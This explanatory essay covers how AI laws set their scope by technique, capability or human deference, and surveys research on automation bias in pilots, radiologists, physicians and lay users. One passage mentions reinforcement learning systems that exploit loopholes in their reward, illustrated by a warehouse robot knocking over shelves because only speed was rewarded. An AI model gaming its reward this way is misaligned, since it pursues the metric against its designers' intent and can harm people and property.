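# Defining regulated AI by human deference rather than technical architecture

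## How laws decide which AI systems they cover

Every law on artificial intelligence has a scope trigger, a condition that decides whether the law applies to a particular system or a particular use of it. Legislators often write the trigger as a description of the technology, such as "machine learning" or software that draws inferences from data. They can also base it on how people use the technology, so that the law applies when a system's output determines or heavily influences a decision about, say, a job or a loan. In practice, this second kind of trigger depends on deference, the extent to which a person's decision follows a system's output because the system produced it. Both kinds of trigger are in force today, sometimes in the same statute.

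*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom, where and from when. The scope trigger mostly concerns what the law regulates. Schuett also separates the clause that sets the scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition of the term it uses ("AI means..."). Because the two are separate, a legislature can define AI very widely and still regulate little of it. For example, it might attach duties only to systems that play a part in a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to things like work, housing, credit, education or health care.

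New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates some software that scores or sorts job applicants. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates across groups. In one of the department's illustrations, 48% of men and 47% of women are selected, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.979. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. An employer whose tool falls outside the law has none of these duties, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to its hiring.

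Under New York City's AI hiring law, the employer first decides whether its tool is covered. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by publishing no audit, since some may use no such tool and others may have decided, without having to announce it, that theirs falls outside the definition. The city has done little to find out which of these explanations applies. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employment law firm Littler has nonetheless warned employers that a decision that a tool is not covered may be challenged, and that they should be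 able to document it "in practice as well as on paper."

### Technique, capability and role

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) traces almost every AI definition in current or proposed law to one of four sources: a 2018 US defense act, a 2019 recommendation by the OECD (an intergovernmental body for economic policy), a 2019 congressional bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and the EU's AI Act. To understand which systems a law covers, it is more useful to sort definitions by what a regulator has to examine: the technique behind the system, the system's capabilities, or the role its output plays in a decision.

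The defense act, formally the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, defines AI partly by technique. One of its five alternative clauses covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning" that approximates a cognitive task, and another names neural networks. The remaining clauses describe abilities, such as working without significant human oversight. A broad definition was useful because Congress wanted the Pentagon to be able to coordinate its AI programs and justify spending on them. Mark Dalton, in a chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, argues that this breadth causes trouble when drafters reuse the text in regulation. The clause on techniques could arguably cover basic statistics or rule-based software, and the act doesn't define how much oversight is "significant." Schuett suggests a much narrower approach, naming a single method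 such as supervised learning, in which a computer learns from labeled examples to match inputs to outputs.

A definition by capability describes what a system can do and leaves the method open. The current text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs," which can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because it considered the former more tangible for policymaking. The 2019 version listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*, pointed out that this arguably left out systems that generate images and other content. The OECD added "content" in November 2023.

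The same revision brought in the verb "infers," which pulls the definition some way back toward technique. Margaret Mitchell, a machine learning researcher who wrote the chapter on it for Cavello and colleagues, finds that it errs in both directions. A traditional weather forecasting system, which runs on the equations of physics, meets the definition although few people would call it AI. Rule-based programs such as the early chatbot ELIZA do not "infer" in any ordinary sense, although people do call them AI. Such faults spread, because Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of the definitions in regulations and standards descend from the OECD's work. (Some recent laws use a cruder stand-in for capability, the amount of computing power that went into training a model.)

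Definitions by technique and by capability are both architecture-based, meaning that they pick out systems by how they work. In principle, an inspector could apply either kind using only the software and its documentation.

A definition by role sends the inspector to the office where people use the software. New York City's law does this in part. The statute, New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code*, begins with technique, since it covers only computational processes that derive from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. It then adds that the tool must "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed that phrase to three situations:

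- the employer relies on the score alone;
- the employer gives the score more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the score to overrule a conclusion that rests on other factors, including a person's judgment.

Early screening can count, even where people make the final hiring decision.

### What a legal definition has to achieve

Complaints about AI definitions tend to repeat themselves, and Schuett turned them into a checklist, drawing on EU and US legal principles. A good legal definition should be:

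- not over-inclusive, meaning that it leaves out cases that need no regulation given the law's purpose;
- not under-inclusive, meaning that it leaves out nothing the law ought to reach;
- precise enough that one can tell clearly whether a case falls under it;
- understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge;
- practicable, so that deciding a case takes little effort and only information that people typically have;
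- flexible enough to survive technical progress.

The first requirement comes from the principle of proportionality, and the second from the aim of making laws effective. Precision and understandability have stronger legal backing than the last two requirements, which are matters of good drafting. EU law requires legal certainty, and US courts can strike down a statute if people have to guess at its meaning.

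Schuett's admittedly subjective scoring rates general definitions of "AI" as over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and good only on flexibility. Naming a technique makes a definition precise, but it can still cover too much or too little. A game-playing program can use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) without needing regulation, and no single technique accounts for all the harm a legislature may worry about. Defining AI by capability has similar problems. For example, a definition based on the ability to move physical objects would cover both industrial robots and vending machines. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that rely on supervised learning and are used by police.

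The complaint legislators hear most is that a definition covers too much. In 2017, New York City set up a task force to examine the city's own automated systems. O'Shaughnessy recounts that it spent much of its 18 months discussing what counted as an automated system, after a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. Tomkowitz (2026) raised much the same objection in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that definitions in a new set of city bills "could capture routine software tools." Although the lobby has an obvious interest in narrow laws, the drafting problem it describes is real.

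Whether a law should exclude simple software depends on whether a system's technique predicts its risk. Schuett assumes that to some extent it does, and writes that a recruiting system using a simple statistical approach would not pose the same risks as one using supervised learning. O'Shaughnessy describes a case that suggests otherwise. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, UK regulators used an algorithm to derive students' grades from teacher assessments and historical data. Its statistical methods were decades old, yet it raised the bias problems that people usually associate with complex systems, and high-level civil servants resigned over it. This is only one case, and complex systems do fail in ways that simple ones don't, for instance when they meet situations missing from their training data. Their reasoning is also harder to inspect. But the exam case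 suggests that a method's age is a poor guide to whether it will carry past patterns of unfairness into new decisions. O'Shaughnessy concludes that regulators should start with a broad scope and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms that particular complex algorithms cause.

Schuett's comparison has no separate entry for a system's role in a decision. The closest entry is "automated decision-making," which he treats as a capability and which excludes systems that only make suggestions. By his checklist, role-based definitions are flexible. In her timeline in Cavello and colleagues, Eleanor Tursman notes that the arrival of ChatGPT led drafters to modify capability-based definitions, while definitions that disregard the technology needed no update. Role-based definitions seem weaker on precision and practicability because they depend on how people work, which the developer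 (the party that builds or sells the system) may never see. The deployer, which uses the system in its decisions, is better placed to know, but even it may not know how much its staff rely on a score.

### One applicant-scoring tool, built three ways

In the retail chain example, a thousand people have applied to manage stores. A tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a recruiter looks at the score alongside the application and decides whom to interview. The chain could get these scores in very different ways.

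An employer could score job applications with a spreadsheet. The head of personnel decides that experience is worth up to 50 points, a management certificate 30 and local knowledge 20, and a formula adds them up. The employer could also use a statistical model. An analyst feeds in the records of past employees, and a computer works out which details of their applications correlated with good performance reviews and how much weight each should get. Or the employer could send every application to a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to generate text, and ask for a score and a few sentences of explanation.

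| How the law draws its scope | Spreadsheet with fixed weights | Statistical model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: a computer learns the weights from data | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Capability: the system infers how to generate outputs | Probably outside | Probably inside | Inside |
| Capability: training compute above a threshold | Outside | Outside | Possibly inside, with duties for the model's developer |
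| Role: the score drives the decision | Inside if the recruiter relies on it | Inside if the recruiter relies on it | Inside if the recruiter relies on it |
| Technique and role together, as in New York City | Outside | Inside if the recruiter relies on it | Inside if the recruiter relies on it |

The definitions give different results for the spreadsheet. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule requires that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance. Here a person did both, so the chain does not need an audit, however closely the recruiter follows the total. The OECD's current wording probably leads to the same result, since the formula infers nothing that the head of personnel had not already decided. The 2019 wording arguably does cover the spreadsheet, because it required only a machine-based system that makes recommendations for human-defined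 objectives.

A pure role test gives the same answer for all three versions if the recruiter treats the scores alike. This fits the applicant's position, since someone the recruiter turns down for scoring 41 loses the same interview whether the score came from a formula or a neural network. California's 2025 privacy rules, which Cavello and colleagues reproduce in draft, come close to this approach. They exempt spreadsheets and calculators only if these tools do not replace human decision-making.

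When a law defines regulated AI by how much people defer to it, coverage can change while the software stays the same. Suppose an employer ranks job finalists by giving a statistical model's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and references 30%. New York City's rule applies because the score outweighs each of the others. If the employer cuts the score to 33% and raises the interview to 37%, the rule on paper no longer covers the tool or requires an audit. The percentages don't show whether recruiters have changed how they choose.

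### Deference, agreement and overreliance

Agreement means that the final decision matches the system's output, whatever the reason. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 20 of 100 applicants, and the recruiter invites exactly those 20. All 100 decisions agree with the tool, but deference may be far lower. If the recruiter would have picked the same 20 people without seeing any scores, the tool changed none of her decisions. If she would have picked 14 of them and six others, it changed 12 decisions, because six people gained an interview and six lost one. The employer's records would look identical in both cases.

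Deference can be sensible, and the chain presumably wanted good advice from the tool. Overreliance is the harmful kind of deference, which is following a system's output when it is wrong. Suppose that three of the six people who lost their interviews were stronger candidates by the chain's own standards, and scored badly only because the tool gave no credit for foreign diplomas. In those three decisions the recruiter overrelied on the tool. To identify them, someone has to establish both that the score swayed her and what the right decision would have been.

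Many role-based laws avoid both problems by looking at the conditions under which people work. Meaningful human involvement is review by a person with the knowledge, information, time and authority to reach a different result. California's rules include most of these conditions, requiring the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reviews 400 applications in an afternoon, seeing only a name and a score for each, would not qualify. If she had proper training, the full file and the authority to decide differently, she would qualify, and the chain's tool could then fall outside the California definition even if she invited exactly the people it had ranked highest.

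## The case for making coverage depend on deference

If the purpose of a law were to regulate a technology, it would be odd for coverage to depend on how a recruiter works. It makes more sense if the aim is to prevent the harm that people suffer when someone acts on a system's mistakes. Several authors have defended parts of this view, and together their points make the following argument:

1. A wrong or biased output harms people when it settles a decision about them and nobody effectively checks it.
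2. The technique behind a system is a poor guide to whether this will happen.
3. A law should cover whatever causes the harm that legislators want to prevent.
4. So coverage should depend on the role that a system's output plays in a decision.

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems* (2026) argues that people who make decisions with the help of risk scores "trust these scores implicitly," and so let errors and biases into their own judgments "without contest." This is too sweeping, since people sometimes ignore or override a system after seeing it make mistakes, as Richardson (2022) notes in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*. But the case for making coverage depend on deference requires only that mistakes do more damage where people do defer, which is hard to dispute. Richardson adds that heavy workloads and inexperience encourage deference, and inspecting the software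 would reveal neither.

The claim about technique appears in *What's in a Name*, a survey of definitions by the US privacy group EPIC, which argues that a simpler system does not necessarily have "a lesser capacity to be harmful or inaccurate." Richardson gives an example from Idaho, where a formula in an Excel spreadsheet cut Medicaid (public health coverage) benefits by 20% or 30% for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients' health got worse, and a federal court found the cuts unconstitutional.

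COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, is far more elaborate, with 137 variables, but *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems* notes that age and past convictions alone give comparable accuracy. A judge who deferred to a two-line points table would therefore make roughly as many mistakes as one who deferred to COMPAS, though they might affect different people. A definition based on architecture can still treat such systems differently. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the EU's AI Act counts a system that decides asylum claims as AI if it learned its method from data, but not if it directly applies rules people wrote.

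Schuett supports the principle that coverage should follow harm, since he wants legislators to define a law's scope by the risks they hope to reduce. This principle alone doesn't justify looking at the role of the output, which could be an even worse guide to harm than technique. The claim about unchecked outputs provides the missing reason, because it makes the output's role part of the cause of harm. In Quartz's *To regulate AI, lawmakers must define it, and that's hard*, the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry similarly argues for focusing on the outcomes of AI systems rather than on what goes into the algorithms. Outcomes are slightly different from roles, though, because regulators often see outcomes only after someone has suffered.

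Legislators can choose how broadly to apply the argument. Richardson offers a wide definition and a narrow one, both developed in workshops with researchers and practitioners from several fields. The wide definition suits laws that only gather information, such as a requirement that agencies list the systems they use, while the narrow one suits laws that impose substantial burdens, such as audits or bans. The narrow definition covers systems that use computation "to aid or replace government decisions, judgments, and/or policy implementation" and that affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. Both definitions avoid terms like "neural networks" because Richardson doubts that judges, officials and the public would understand them consistently, and because techniques change.

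Even the narrow definition covers more than the argument strictly supports, since a system can aid a decision without determining it. A legislator might accept this because deference is hard to observe from outside. If the law covers every tool that feeds into a decision about benefits, an agency can't avoid the law by insisting that its staff think for themselves. However, the law then also covers tools that staff consult and mostly ignore.

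### From "facilitates" to "serves as a basis"

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that US senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced in 2019, was an early attempt to put this approach into law. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, require companies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems. The bill defined such a system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" and that affects consumers. It mentioned machine learning and statistics only as examples. Winters, Cavello and Richardson, writing in the 2026 handbook by Cavello and colleagues, each discuss one stage in the history of this wording.

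Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America thinks the phrase significantly narrowed the bill. He says it made coverage "very easy" to avoid, because companies could present their processes "as less automated than they are." Taken literally, the phrase is broad, since a score that merely saves a recruiter time arguably facilitates her decision. Winters's worry makes more sense if the company describes the process. An employer could say that its recruiter decides and that the score is only background information, and the definition offers no way to test that claim. Winters reports that the law professors Andrew Selbst and Margot Kaminski praised the bill's ambition but found key parts of it unclear.

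The 2022 version covers "any system, software, or process" that uses computation, if the result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment." B Cavello, who has advised Wyden on algorithmic accountability, explains that the old wording anthropomorphized AI systems by describing them as if they took part in deciding. The new wording accurately describes the software as producing a result that somebody then uses. The drafters also replaced "computational process" to leave less room for creative readings of "process."

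The 2022 bill also changed what companies would have to assess. It introduced the "augmented critical decision process," meaning any activity that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision, for example about housing or health care. According to Cavello, the reason was that harm doesn't come only from flaws in software. Automation can also speed up and spread a process that was already harmful, while hiding who is responsible for it. Suppose a landlord rejects everyone who has ever been named in an eviction case, including tenants who won. A computer could apply this policy to thousands of people without error, so an assessment of the software alone might find nothing wrong.

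Congress did not pass the 2022 bill, but the White House referred to its definition in that year's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* and the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* keep the idea of assessing the whole process.

"A basis" is a much easier standard to meet than deference. If a recruiter glances at a score and gives it little weight, the score is still arguably one basis for her decision. California's privacy regulator set a stricter standard in the rules it adopted in September 2025. A tool counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the category the rules regulate, only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Richardson's entry on the California rules, the regulator did not list techniques because it wanted to describe what these tools do in practice. It also defined "artificial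 intelligence" separately, which she reads as a sign that the two terms are not interchangeable. The California test is therefore closer to the argument about unchecked outputs, but it requires more evidence about how people work.

### Five objections

Developers can reasonably complain that they don't know how customers will behave. A vendor might sell the same ranking tool to one employer whose recruiters read every file and another that interviews anyone who scores above 70. The 2022 bill partly addresses this by setting different criteria for companies that use a system in critical decisions and companies that supply one. According to Cavello, the test for suppliers is whether they intend others to use the tool in such decisions, or whether others are likely to. A vendor can answer that without knowing how closely any recruiter follows the scores.

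Cavello and colleagues note that developers find it harder to forecast uses as their systems become more general. Someone is probably pasting résumés into a general chatbot, for example. For such products, most duties would have to fall on the deployer, which may lack the access to test the model properly. The reply to developers is therefore satisfactory for specialized tools but only partly so for general ones.

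Coverage that depends on behavior can also change over time. An insurer's staff might double-check a claims-scoring program in January and accept everything it recommends by June. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems* describes such a "snowball effect," in which "initial deference begets habitual reliance." The law would then cover the insurer's program even though the insurer never decided to do anything differently. Defenders can reply that laws often apply to conduct rather than to objects. Schuett quotes the legal scholars Casey and Lemley, who argue that cars need "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" rather than rules on whether a car counts as a robot. But the insurer has no equivalent of a speedometer for measuring deference. Legislators can reduce the problem by tying coverage to a tool's use in a type of decision, as in the 2022 bill, so that coverage changes only when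 the company gives the tool a new purpose. They would then be regulating use in general, including use by skeptical staff.

A company might also try to avoid coverage by hiring someone to click "approve" on every output, and choices of this kind may partly explain why so few New York City employers have published audits. Lawmakers can prevent this by setting conditions that the reviewer must meet, as California does. They can also cover systems that merely "aid" decisions, as Richardson's narrow definition does, so that adding a reviewer doesn't change whether a system is covered.

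The California solution requires someone to find out what the reviewer actually does, but it gives companies a reason to introduce proper review. They would not have that reason if the law covered them with or without it. Which solution is better probably depends on how well regulators can tell real review from sham review.

The objection about justified deference is harder to answer. Richardson herself cites decades of research suggesting that statistical models outperform human experts at some kinds of prediction, although she thinks this ignores existing inequalities and how officials use their discretion. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly reject 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants, and a model would wrongly reject only six. If the law imposes costly duties on the model alone, the bank may keep its officers, and four more of every 100 creditworthy applicants would be denied a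 loan. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) makes a similar complaint about the original bill, arguing that if a decision carries a high risk of harming consumers, it "should make no difference" whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

A law can cover a system without implying that people are wrong to defer to it, which partly answers the objection. The bank can't know that its model makes fewer mistakes until it has tested the model, and a duty to assess the system would require that test. A flawed model can also repeat the same mistake in every branch, whereas one officer's prejudices affect only her own cases. Research on how people use AI advice supports separating whether people defer to a system from whether they should. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person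 follows the AI's recommendation, and separately measures the losses from relying on it too much or too little. A legislature could likewise use deference to decide who has to test a system, and reserve penalties for those whose systems do damage. This answers the objection fairly well if the duty is a modest assessment, but less well if it is a long approval process or a ban.

Cavello calls the familiar complaint that a role-based law would cover every spreadsheet "dismissive." Defenders of such a law accept that it would cover some spreadsheets, and the Idaho case suggests that it should. The 2022 bill limits its scope by applying only to companies above a certain size and only to critical decisions, and by excluding "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting and data storage. Richardson reports that industry groups objected to California's rules partly because the exceptions,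 such as the one for spreadsheets, were "not fixed." Companies prefer a list of exempt products that they can check once. But Richardson argues in her 2022 article that blanket exemptions encourage developers to redesign their products to fit the exempt category. For example, a company that wanted to avoid an audit could move its scoring formula into a spreadsheet.

Richardson tests her definitions on two kinds of everyday software. An email spam filter uses computation to classify messages, but government agencies don't use it to make decisions about people, so she would exempt it. Accounting software requires a closer look because an agency may use it only to record payments and manage payroll, but some packages also help officials decide whom to lay off or which services to cut. Her approach produces answers, but a business or agency has to consider how it uses each program. This could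 burden small organizations, which is one argument for a size threshold like the one in the 2022 bill.

### Two rival proposals

Schuett also finds technique insufficient on its own, but his alternative is narrower than deference. He wants legislators to name specific risks and build each law's scope around them, which can mean naming an application (what a system is used for). A law on self-driving cars, for example, could use the six levels of driving automation in an existing industry standard. He thinks defining AI by application is the best way to avoid covering too much, because the risks legislators have in mind are often specific to one application. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* similarly advises US states to define "the particular systems of concern" rather than look for one definition that fits everything.

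This approach has clear advantages. A company can usually tell whether it sells facial recognition software, even if it doesn't know how much police officers trust the matches. The approach can also cover risks that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Some of Schuett's examples come from reinforcement learning, where a system may exploit loopholes in how its designers reward it, or disturb its surroundings while pursuing its main goal. If a warehouse robot knocks over shelves because its designers rewarded only speed, nobody has deferred to it, so a deference test would miss the problem.

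Schuett's proposal requires legislators to anticipate the risks, but he himself thinks that new applications will almost certainly emerge, and legislators may need to amend the law for each one. His categories also leave out systems that only make suggestions, though this gap is easier to fill. He favors combining elements, so legislators could name an application such as hiring and then specify the role that the output must play. Laws on consequential decisions already do roughly this. His proposal therefore differs from a deference test mostly in how much legislators should specify in advance.

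In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, Tomić and Štimac (2025) look for features that stay the same as AI products change. They compare AI to an octopus, which can change its color and shape but always has three hearts and eight limbs. They argue that every AI system likewise has a decision model, data, and an interface through which people use it. For each component, they identify three issues for regulators to examine. For the decision model, these are the suitability of the statistical model, the rule that turns its forecasts into actions, and the quality of the training data. The framework draws on their professional experience, five interviews, and more than 20 position papers, policy briefs and media reports, so it is better seen as informed judgment than a tested method.

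Tomić and Štimac developed their framework mainly to improve the EU's AI Act, which concentrates its duties on high-risk systems. It would let a regulator deal with biased data in an ordinary consumer product without reclassifying the whole product as high-risk. This seems useful, but it concerns what regulators should examine once a law applies. If the framework were used to decide which systems the law covers, it would exclude very little, because almost any software that helps with decisions has all three components. Even a spreadsheet for scoring job applicants has a formula with a cutoff, the applicants' details and a screen. Tomić and Štimac largely accept this limit, since they want their framework to accompany a definition of which systems regulators have authority over.

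Sun and colleagues also define AI by its components. They separate the model, which consists of trained parameters and an architecture, from the system, which adds an interface and other parts. The distinction helps regulators divide responsibility among companies, but it leaves out the person who reads the output.

Tomić and Štimac do account for that person. In one of their examples, a radiology tool estimates the probability that a patient has a condition, and a preset threshold determines whether the tool flags an area of the scan. Sometimes a doctor reviews the probabilities herself. Tomić and Štimac count her decision as part of what regulators should oversee, because of "the system's influence on that decision." A regulator can find the preset threshold in the software, but would need to study the doctor's decisions to learn how high a probability has to be before she acts on it.

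## When people follow a machine's advice, and when they do not

By the 1990s, psychologists were measuring how far people defer to machines in aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since done the same in hospitals, courts and welfare offices. People often follow wrong advice even when they could easily check it, and they also ignore correct advice. Sometimes the same people do both with the same tool.

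### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads people to act on a system's wrong output (an error of commission) or to miss something because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). For example, a radiologist might order a biopsy because software flagged a harmless shadow, or overlook a tumor that she would have found without the software.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, describes how 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made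 mistakes, but that the gauges and map never did.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3%, so the aid must have caused most of the omissions. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

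The aid was still useful overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An airline that looked only at the total would have been right to install the aid, but might never have noticed the new errors.

The students even underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar gap between opinion and behavior among professional pilots in a simulated flight. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although they had five other indicators to consult. Afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An investigator who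 asks recruiters whether they check a tool's scores may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

Skitka tested whether adding a second person or telling people to check would reduce errors, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen each time. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission. These were students earning course credit, so trained crews might do better, though Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a companion study of two-pilot crews.

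Errors of omission create a problem for legal drafting. Suppose a hiring tool highlights promising candidates, and a busy recruiter never opens the other files. The other candidates lose their chance because of the tool, but a law that applies only when someone acts on an output might not cover them, since the tool produced no output about them. Legislators can cover such cases by stating that the absence of a flag or recommendation counts as an output.

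### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from health care, aviation and research on human-computer interaction. Most research found that clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a specific patient, improved performance overall. But wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would otherwise be wrong in 20 cases out of 100 would be wrong in about 25.

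Some later experiments found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

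| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect on routine work is probably smaller. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. Diagnostic Imaging noted that the study also did not compare the results with unaided reading. Some radiologists would presumably have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway, so we can't tell from the table how many errors the suggestions caused. But it would be hard to explain why even very experienced readers did so much worse on those images if the wrong suggestions had no influence.

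A smaller study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers interpreted 60 cases without help, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations. But when the tool wrongly flagged healthy patients, the readers correctly cleared them 39% of the time, up from 21% without it. A regulator who measured only how often readers rejected the tool's marks would therefore have concluded that they were judging independently, and overlooked the fall in detection when the tool missed a cancer.

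Language models add the risk that wrong advice comes with a fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference materials and recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

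Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The effect on the three flawed cases was presumably larger, since the average includes three cases in which both groups received good advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares the effects of wrong and right advice but does not show whether these physicians would have done better without any.

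### "Cognitive surrender" among lay people

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a broader section of the public on seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

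People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points, and their confidence did not fall significantly if they received more wrong answers.

When participants opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. They opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, so they followed a wrong answer on roughly 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot was faulty. Even this probably overstates deference, because the chatbot gave wrong answers that people tend to give by themselves, and some participants would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to how many mistakes the chatbot caused, and it amounts to about one puzzle in seven, which is still a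 lot for an optional tool.

It is less clear whether people stopped thinking, because someone who reads the explanation, considers it and finds it convincing gives the same final answer as someone who immediately copies the chatbot's answer. The difference may not matter much for a law based on deference, since both people changed their answer because of the chatbot. It matters more for laws that depend on whether a human review was meaningful.

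### People who hold back

There is good evidence that people sometimes discount a machine's advice, so legislators cannot treat every decision made with AI advice as the machine's decision. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment.

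The radiologists in this experiment also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. A blurry patch that resembles pneumonia may mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

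In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) also found that people gained little from good advice. They randomly gave 50 physicians either a language model and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians who had the model may have distrusted it, or they may simply have been bad at asking it questions.

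In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answers and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time, so they rejected about a third of the advice that would have corrected them. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

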